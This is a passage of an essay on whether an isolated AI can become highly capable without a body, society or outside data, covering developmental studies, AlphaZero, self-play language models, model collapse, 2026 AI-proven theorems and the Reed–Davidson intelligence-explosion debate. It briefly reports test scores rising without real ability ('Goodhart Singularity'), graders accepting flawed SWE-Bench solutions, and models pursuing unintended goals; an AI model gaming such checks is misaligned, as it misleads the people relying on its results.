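*Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) describes a later replication with two new groups of passive kittens. One group could control the movement of an automated cart, and the other sat still and watched moving toy cars. Neither group walked, but both responded properly to the cliff. The experimenters concluded that kittens need to pay attention to a changing scene, but that it matters little whether their own walking changes it. All the kittens could move their heads and eyes, so none was completely passive. Held and Hein's passive kittens may have seen as well as the active ones but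 not learned to connect what they saw with where to put their feet.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin also tested the role of action in people. They blindfolded 35 pairs of volunteers and gave each person a device that turned distance into vibration. A bar joined the two devices, so when one person moved a hand, the other's hand moved too. Both then judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment produced no evidence that controlling the movement improved perception, although several people said they had relied on strategies other than sensing the objects in space. Adults who already know how to perceive may also differ from infants who are still learning. But taken together, this work gives only weak support to the idea that a mind has to produce its own experience by moving a body.

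Isolation from other people does more lasting damage. The most famous case is Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her shut in a room until she was thirteen. She later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Her father also abused and half-starved her, so nobody can say how much of her difficulty with grammar was due to missing language. *Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure* (Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi, 2002) avoided that problem by comparing deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing signed well, while those who were born deaf and had little exposure to any language as small children had much worse grammar.

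Chollet used children raised in the wild as evidence that intelligence comes from culture. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Yudkowsky compares the need for company with the need for light. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly in the dark, although much of its design is in the genes. Nearly all young animals have light, so natural selection didn't favor a visual system that could develop without it. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so their brains could evolve to depend on company. Their failure to develop alone doesn't show how much information they get from society, or whether an engineer could build a mind that needs less. This is a good answer to the argument from feral children, but it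 does little to establish how much healthy adults' intelligence depends on their culture.

Nicaraguan Sign Language is a partial counterexample to the view that learners must get their language from others. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another and communicated with their families through simple home-made signs. A school that opened in Managua in 1977 brought together about fifty deaf children, and hundreds more followed. The teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children developed their own sign language.

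Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) studied the growth of Nicaraguan Sign Language in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*. They asked people to describe cartoon events, such as a character rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Signers who joined the community later used separate signs for the two more often than those who joined earlier. Having separate parts that can be recombined is a basic feature of language, and these children used such parts much more consistently than anyone they could have learned from.

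So a group of people can create a language that nobody gave them. But the children needed one another, since none of them had got nearly as far alone at home, and they had bodies and an ordinary physical world to talk about. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested whether signers could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. The first generation, who had created a simpler version of the language and were by then in their twenties, did worse than signers about ten years younger. Decades of experience in the world had not taught them to do this well, but they improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing.

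The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans dominate the planet because they learn from one another, and that individuals aren't especially clever on their own. In one study he discusses, 105 toddlers, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans took the same tests. The toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. In an experiment by Henrich and his colleagues, students learned to recreate an image with editing software and left instructions for the next group. Over ten generations, students who could learn from five predecessors became much more skilful than those who could learn from only one.

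John Franklin's expedition sailed to the Arctic in 1845 with years of supplies, and all 129 men who entered the ice died, many of them on or near an island where Inuit families knew how to live. Henrich also describes how the Tukanoans of the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but some of the poison would remain and do harm over years. A person experimenting without others' help would probably stop there. People who follow the full method don't need to know why it works.

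This evidence supports Turing more than it supports Heylighen. Franklin's men had bodies, senses and constant feedback from the Arctic, but they lacked the knowledge that others had accumulated there. Direct experience may also be too slow or ambiguous to teach one mind what it needs to know, as with manioc. If accumulated knowledge matters most, lacking a body may handicap an AI much less than lacking books would.

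### How much experience a mind needs

Chollet also claims that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that every mind is specialised for its own environment. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days.

MIRI's reply points out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky uses a coin of unknown bias as an example. Suppose every bias is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip will be heads is

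(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The formula, Laplace's rule of succession, initially gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 0.67. It works for a coin with any bias, and within a couple of hundred flips it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. It can't detect a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. Some learners are therefore more general than others in practice, even though none is best in all conceivable worlds. As for the octopus, Yudkowsky expects that people at a control panel could learn to steer a robot with eight arms, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

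Yudkowsky's main point is that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. An AI may have to learn how to use a new body, but this might take three days instead of three decades. He is right that Chollet's argument skips this step. But his coin example doesn't show that a little experience is enough, because a coin has only one unknown quantity and the world has an enormous number. Some kinds of learning seem to need a lot of experience, since developers train current language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yudkowsky's evidence for fast learning is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human in three days. That success may not extend beyond games, because a program can practise Go without any contact with the world.

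Chalmers answers the objection from embodiment and culture differently. He says that if a mind needs a body and a society, its builders can provide them. They could put the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the brain. He thinks this also answers Heylighen's worry about values, because Heylighen's only stated reason for it is that values require a rich environment.

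This reply is convincing about what is possible, but what it describes could take a long time. Chalmers's rough schedule for emulating a human brain allows until the end of this century to simulate individual neurons well, another century for the brain's remaining structure, and a further century for embodiment and interaction with an environment. That fits his timescale of centuries, but if a body and a society took a century to build, they would rule out a singularity by 2030. Simulation also requires compute, and an AI can learn from a simulated world only what that world's designers knew or could calculate.

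On the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Chollet's claim about civilisation. Barak agrees that intelligence alone has seldom given individuals great influence, and cites the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he disagrees that science progresses linearly. Physics has helped people build better computers, and computers now help physicists, so progress in each field speeds progress in the other. He also thinks that simulating average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate discovery. If so, a single AI would not need to surpass civilisation, because many copies could form their own society.

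Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that a single mind can't compete with a community. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with guidance from four strong players. This shows how badly large groups can combine their abilities, but not that Kasparov could have done without a community, since he had spent his life studying other people's games. His victory fits quite well with Turing's account, in which a person first absorbs the techniques of others and may then go further than any of them.

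Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers, but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might make progress fifty times as fast. No data support the figure, but his reasoning shows that a defender of the intelligence explosion can grant that contact with the world matters and still expect very rapid change.

### Machines trained on the written record

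Turing's isolated man never learned other people's techniques, but a language model learns from a large share of everything people have written down. Even without a network connection, it lacks only new contact, roughly like a well-read adult on a desert island. Web access and users provide that contact, but the model still lacks a body. The premise that an artificial brain gets no feedback from the world is therefore false for most systems now in use, though their feedback is mostly digital.

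A model in pre-training is somewhat like the kitten in the basket, because it receives a record of what others did and saw without acting itself. It still acquires grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability, which contradicts the view that interaction through a body has to come first. It gets much better at carrying out tasks through reinforcement learning, in which it acts and gets feedback. This supports a weaker form of the first premise, in which action helps turn knowledge into skill but can be as simple as writing a program and seeing whether it runs.

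The premise about values has proved to be a weak argument against machine intelligence. Models can describe human preferences in great detail because people have written so much about them, and developers provide further guidance by rating answers. A model may still pursue goals its developers didn't intend, which could make a powerful AI dangerous. But it could be just as capable, because a model needs only some standard of success to improve, and that standard doesn't have to be wise or humane.

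Henrich's work suggests that written instructions for many skills may be incomplete or may never have existed, because people pass these skills on by showing others what to do, often without knowing which steps matter. A model can learn about manioc from text because anthropologists studied it, but not about the many practices that nobody has studied. A disconnected model can't get that information from the people who follow those practices either. Tom Reed's version of the isolation argument starts from a similar gap in records of how people do their jobs, so it also applies to systems with internet access.

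Success in some fields is also weak evidence of ability in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that the intelligence of AI systems is not a single linear quantity. On this view, an excellent result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability, and an obvious blunder doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An AI that proves a famous theorem therefore refutes the claim that a mind without a body cannot be highly intelligent, but doesn't show whether such a mind could run a hospital ward.

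Heylighen was wrong in his main expectation about stand-alone AI, that it could not be intelligent without a high-bandwidth exchange with the outside world through senses and movement. Systems trained largely on text have solved famous mathematical problems without one. He was also wrong that superhuman ability could exist only in a distributed network. Developers can copy a trained model to a single data centre and disconnect it, and it will prove theorems as well as before.

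He was closer to the truth about where such abilities come from. No program became generally competent in isolation. Today's models depend on the writing, judgements and feedback of a vast number of people, an arrangement that looks much like the Global Brain. AI systems have also acquired physical skills, which are hard to learn from text, more slowly than verbal ones, as his emphasis on the body would suggest. His fixed-point argument remains largely untested for general abilities, because developers keep supplying their systems with new outside data.

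## What AI systems have learned without outside data

Heylighen expected a program that works on its own output to stagnate. Researchers have since built many such programs. Some learned to play chess at a superhuman level, while others ended up producing gibberish. The outcome depends mostly on whether there is a check outside the model that separates good output from bad.

### How AlphaZero learned chess from the rules

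AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, remains the standard example of learning in strict isolation. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, giving each the rules of its game but no human games.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move. It also produces a number, *v*, that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first the moves and predictions are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

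1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and on moves that it has not tried often.
2. It picks a move at random, favouring those that the simulations visited most, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
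4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that *v* moves closer to *z*, and the network's move probabilities, *p*, move closer to *π*, the share of the simulations that went to each move.

The adjustment in the last step reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the weights, the sum runs over the possible moves, and the final term stops the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2 and the side to move went on to win. The squared error is 0.64, and the update raises the rating. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but 60 per cent of the simulations went to it, the update raises that probability too.

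The loop doesn't get stuck at a low level, because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. The network learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search better. When the network overrates a kind of position, training on the resulting losses corrects the error.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
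| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake a leading earlier program | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Wins, draws and losses in a final match of 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve chess openings that people play most often. People had developed these openings over centuries of play, but AlphaZero was able to work them out from the rules.

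Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that the program was given. It had the rules, which determine which moves are legal, when a game is over and who has won. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. They supplied a learning algorithm too, along with a great deal of computing power, including 5,000 specialised chips to generate training games.

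So a closed loop can go far past the human level. But board games suit this method unusually well, because the rules provide both a perfect simulator and an indisputable result. AlphaZero also played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten a day about 12,000 years. It learned far less from each game than a person does, but this didn't matter because computers can play games so quickly. The loop also has an end point, since a player can't improve on perfect play.

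### The same loop for language models

A language model can practise in much the same way. It attempts problems, a verifier checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers usually supply problems that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead had a single model both set the problems and solve them.

Each problem consists of a short computer program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples and also works on others the model hasn't seen. To verify answers, the system runs every proposed program in the programming language Python, which gives the correct result. It discards programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different outputs when run twice. The only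 example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The model earns a reward for proposing problems of the right difficulty. If it solves a problem in every attempt or in none, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, which is 0.75 for a problem it solves in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves in seven. This favours problems that the model can only just solve, and the problems get harder as the model improves.

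Zhao and colleagues started with a coding model of 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. Self-play raised the model's average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6, and on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model's, which had trained on human-written problems.

However, "zero data" describes only this stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on that start. The gains were 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On problems like those it practised, the smallest model seemed to stop improving while the larger ones continued. One of Meta's Llama models, which started out very weak at mathematics, gained only 3.2 points from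 self-play, compared with 4.5 from practice on human-written problems. Self-play seems to build on pre-training, and these results don't suggest that it could replace pre-training.

### Why the gains level off

Later systems applied the same idea to other tasks, and several improved for only a few rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. After the second round, the smaller of two models had gained another 2.2 per cent, while the larger model's score had fallen from 0.372 to 0.360. Further rounds brought little or no improvement. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trains models to turn questions into database queries. The larger model scored 57.4, 58.0 and 58.4 after successive rounds, and the smaller one scored 43.7, 45.3 and 44.0.

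A loss of variety may be part of the reason. In *SQL-Zero*, the entropy of the model's output, which measures how much its answers vary, fell from 0.34 before training to about 0.06 by the third round. A model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely finds a better one. But the experiment can't separate this cause from others, such as a limited training budget.

The problems can also become too alike. R-Zero, an early system of this kind, trains one model to write questions that another model is unsure about, and penalises repeated wording. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) compares R-Zero with several alternatives, two of which give up some isolation by using outside material. R-Few shows the question-writing model a small pool of human-labelled examples, and SPICE bases its questions on passages from existing documents.

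A system with no outside verifier can also reinforce its own mistakes. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), the model answers each problem several times, and a fixed rule combines the answers into a label for training. Majority voting is the simplest such rule. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. The majority of nine independent answers will then be right about 73 per cent of the time, so the label is more likely to be right than a single answer. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right just 27 per cent of the time, and training will tend to reinforce the mistake. Voting makes a model more consistent, but this helps only on questions that the model already gets right more often than wrong.

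*J-Zero* (2026) suggests that better design can postpone the plateau. It adds a judge that learns to compare answers while other models learn to write and solve the questions. The judge learns from pairs of answers where how they were produced should show which is better. For example, an answer that a model reached by breaking the problem into parts should be better than one it gave in a single step. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two.

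These experiments used small models. Larger models gained more in *Absolute Zero*, so they might not plateau in the same way. But none of these systems has shown the accelerating gains that an intelligence explosion would require.

### What happens when nothing filters the output

Models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, a problem researchers call model collapse. Much of it comes from sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a thousand words, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on that sample won't learn the word, and neither will any later model. Rare words and facts disappear first, and the text becomes narrower with each generation. Each model also learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds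 its own.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models get worse when trained on text generated by earlier versions. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

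A simple calculation shows why keeping the original data helps so much. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample that its predecessor produced, and every sample is equally noisy. If each sample replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance of the estimate is 100 times its first-generation value. If each generation instead adds its sample to all the earlier data, generation *k* contributes only a *k*-th of the total, so its error counts for less and less. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... times its first-generation value, which never exceeds about 1.64. Models can therefore train on a lot of synthetic data without collapsing if developers keep the human data. To learn anything new, though, a system needs fresh observations or a way to work out something that the data only imply.

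A model's successor can improve by training on the model's own solutions if a verifier checks them first. If a model solves 30 per cent of a set of problems, 70 per cent of its unfiltered solutions are wrong, and a successor that imitates them will learn mostly errors. If a verifier discards the wrong solutions, the successor learns only from correct ones, and may then solve problems that the first model couldn't. But the verifier checks only for correctness, so the solutions can still become less varied with each round of training. To guard against this, AlphaZero's search included random noise, which made the program try moves it would otherwise have ignored.

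### How computation can teach without adding information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, appears to say that none of this can work. One of its basic results is the data-processing inequality. Let *I*(*X*;*Y*) be the information that *Y* carries about *X*, meaning how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If someone computes *Z* from *Y* alone, then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

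so processing data can lose information about the world but never add any. AlphaZero computed its weights from the rules of chess and a stream of random numbers. The random numbers carry no information about chess, so everything the trained network knows about the game was already in the rules. Yet anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon, and no human can beat the program.

The puzzle disappears once we account for the time computing takes. Shannon's measure treats anyone who knows the rules as knowing everything that follows from them, including the best move in every position, but real minds and machines have limited time to work these things out. The number 8,051, for instance, determines its prime factors, so in Shannon's sense the factors add no information. But most people would have to work for a while to find 83 and 97, and could then confirm the answer in seconds by multiplying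 them. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can take years of computing, while checking them remains almost instant. Verifiers are useful because of this gap. Even when a solution takes a long search to find, a system can quickly check that it is correct.

How much an isolated system can learn therefore depends on how much its rules and records already imply, which is a great deal in mathematics. Records of the physical world also imply more than people have noticed. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used recorded irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night they looked. But the inequality is a real limit on questions such as Neptune's color, because no calculation from those records could have shown that the planet is blue.

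### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries with almost no contact with the physical world. In an early example from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet approaches, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. It obtained a new result about the zeta function, on which the hypothesis depends, but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

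On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

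The agents had access to recorded human knowledge, but they had no live internet connection and couldn't experiment on real fluids. Their only new contact with the outside came through prompts from OpenAI's researchers. They did have one another, so they weren't isolated in the way Turing's solitary man was.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, states where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing infinitely many four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere under continuous deformation but not under smooth deformation.

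### What the proofs relied on

All three results drew on existing human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the Navier–Stokes proof to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a singular flow by combining an infinite series of well-behaved ones. The force on the fluid in their construction was not smooth enough for the prize problem, and the agents closed that gap. The Riemann proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "began to leave me in awe". The Poincaré papers use Khovanov homology, a method from the 1990s for telling knots and spaces apart. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об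 опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu says the proof contains new ideas and rests partly on his own work.

None of these discoveries began with rules alone, the way AlphaZero's did, but human mathematicians also learn from others first. Whether AI can create new concepts or only combine old ones matters more for the isolation argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many ideas in that proof that people had "toyed with" but never put together. The full proof seemed to him to use completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the full proof was new theory.

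The systems also relied on exceptionally reliable checking. A proof in Lean spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against the language's axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than any person could check, yet the Lean community certified it within a day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof.

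Such checking reliably establishes that a formal statement is true, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended, and the check doesn't cover explanations in ordinary language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that the Lean proof in the Poincaré case disproves the conjecture by a different route from the papers and leaves out many of their further results.

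OpenAI's researchers also steered the search. They chose the problems and assigned different versions of them to different groups of agents. When about a hundred agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. In Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, the company compares this role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between flowers. This guidance helped, and nobody knows how much longer the agents would have taken without it. But it came from people who didn't know the answer, and it involved no observation of the physical world.

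These proofs are weak evidence of how well AI will do at work that can't be checked as reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding planner has no equivalent of Lean and can't find out whether a plan is good until the wedding takes place.

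## Whether AI researchers in a data centre need the outside world

Tom Reed thinks isolation will hold AI back, while Tom Davidson thinks it will only cause a delay. Their dispute starts from the fact that most paid work is more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem. Both imagine a company that has automated AI research. A huge number of AI researchers work in its data centre with chips, code and a copy of the internet, but have little contact with the rest of the economy. Reed expects them to get better at AI research and score ever higher on tests, but to stay mediocre at running a company or designing a weapon. Davidson expects them to invent a way of learning so efficient that AI can pick up most jobs in competitive industries within about a year.

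### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

Reed argues in four steps:

1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies have no usable record of most tasks for their models to practise on.
3. Simulations can't fill the gap, because an isolated system can't check them against reality and doesn't know what people want.
4. So AI will learn most skills only by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

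His evidence for the first step is how uneven AI's abilities are. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are still far from able to practise law. Reed concludes that a model gets good at whatever its developers let it practise, and gains little elsewhere. This fits the way developers now train models, using environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that companies would work so piecemeal if practice on one task helped much with others. His inference is reasonable, but companies would also pay for these fixes if skills transferred fairly well and only the gaps needed attention.

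To support the second step, he asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Code is an unusually favourable case because the text that programmers leave online is the work itself. Nothing comparable records how people close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group. The ability to learn from little data, called sample efficiency, would not help where there is no data at all. This exaggerates the problem for many jobs, since companies keep emails, drafts and accounts that reveal a good deal about how the work was done. But most of these are private, so AI companies would still need other people's cooperation.

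An isolated system could write its own practice tasks, as the self-play programs did. Reed objects that it would have no way to measure whether practising them improved its performance on real tasks. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Reed's "Goodhart Singularity" is a process in which test scores rise sharply while ability outside the laboratory barely changes. This already happens to some extent in software, even though tests there are unusually good. Reed reports that the people who maintain the programs in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He expects a simulated test of becoming president to be a much worse guide to real ability.

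Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal what they want by what they buy, sell and refuse, and that this information doesn't exist until they make those choices. No simulator can include it, however intelligent. Reed compares this to preparing for Twilight Imperium, a roughly twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks on his strategy, and it fails within minutes of meeting other players. This is a strong argument for testing plans on people, but it applies to human experts too. An entrepreneur can't know how customers will react either, and has to guess and revise. An AI that guessed as well and revised faster would need some contact with the market, though perhaps much less than Reed expects.

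Reed draws heavily on Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating an AI laboratory as a black box in which superintelligence can improve "with no outside dependencies". Bradley also suggests that tasks change as AI enters an industry, so records collected beforehand go out of date. One way around this, according to Reed, is for an AI company to build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Progress would then depend on how fast the company could build and run them. He makes an exception for coding and some legal and marketing work, because AI companies are their own customers in these areas and can see the results.

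### Davidson's reply that learning algorithms transfer

Davidson answers this kind of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He grants that a trained network does badly on tasks far from its training, so a network that has learned only chess can't play Go. But AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games, training from scratch on each. The transformer was designed for language and now also handles images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved in people who hunted on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory. Davidson concludes that if AI researchers find an algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, it will very probably work for real jobs, even if they developed it on digital tasks.

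The AI researchers could also develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then measure how quickly it learns other kinds of tasks, such as the computer game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, an awkward government IT system and a few real-world jobs. They could then revise it until it transferred well. The brain evolved by natural selection without being tested on tasks like these.

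Davidson describes four possible sources of this efficiency. AI researchers might improve the algorithms that train networks from scratch, although he is unsure how much these algorithms have improved so far. They might improve in-context learning, in which a model learns a skill from material in its input without changing its weights. In-context learning already takes far less data than training. They might also generate synthetic data from a few real examples, or replace current neural network methods.

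His examples of transfer don't all support him equally well. AlphaZero's success reveals little about jobs without fixed rules and a clear result. The transformer did work on very different material, but developers still needed a large dataset for each new use. The brain is his best example, because people learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. But natural selection shaped it in the physical world, on an enormous variety of problems, and Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory has varied enough problems to find an equivalent.

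### Learning without human examples

Davidson uses Bradley's distinction between three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more data of the kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or data on skills for which it has none (coverage). He expects shortages of quality and coverage to slow a software explosion, but he doesn't expect quantity to hold it back, because AI researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

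Companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts' knowledge. In "Project Mercury", OpenAI reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can readily supply. To go beyond it, AI has to make better examples than any that exist. One method is to let a model work on a problem for a long time and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This can work where answers are easy to check, but it uses compute, which would already be scarce.

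The problem with coverage also applies to AI research itself. Today's models learned about the transformer far more from millions of posts, tutorials and programs than from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and a model that learns poorly from a few documents will struggle to master it. AI might therefore fall behind human researchers at techniques it invented, even if it matches them at older ones. Davidson calls the resulting delay a paradigm tax. AI can make up for the missing material by writing a large and varied set of examples, or it can learn to need fewer. The delay will disappear once AI learns new techniques as readily as people do.

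Davidson gives an example to explain why neither problem would stop an explosion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes every step take 50 per cent longer, these become six months and a month and a half. Progress is slower, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

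The reasoning is sound if the handicap is the same at every step, but a growing handicap can cancel the acceleration. In Davidson's example, where two successive steps would take four months and one month without the handicap, it would have to quadruple to do so, which seems unlikely. If the second step would instead take three and a half months, a 14 per cent increase would be enough. His conclusion is therefore safe only if the explosion would have been strong without the handicap, with *r* well above 1.

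Data may also have inflated the estimates of *r*. If much of the past growth in software efficiency came from companies buying rapidly growing amounts of data, the estimates attribute gains to researchers that came from the data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years. Davidson accepts that forecasts such as his own have been too aggressive if better data explains much of past progress and becomes much harder to get. He also mentions a possibility that points the other way, though he thinks it less likely. If companies have found each improvement in data harder as they approached the ceiling, past trends already include a growing drag, which might stop growing once AI made its own data.

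### How much less data people need

Davidson's reply depends on AI becoming about as sample-efficient as a person, and AI is still far less efficient. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. This is about right, since sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. So a model gets between about 50,000 and a million times as much language as a person.

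Children also learn from what they see and touch. Patel counts that experience and gets tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which removes much of the difference. But people who are blind or deaf miss a large part of this experience and have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so it can't explain most of why people learn quickly.

Another possible explanation is size. Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights, a twentieth of the brain's number of synapses, and larger networks learn more from each example. He tests this with the formula from the study behind the Chinchilla rule. If *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of data, then

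loss = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^0.34 + *b*/*D*^0.28

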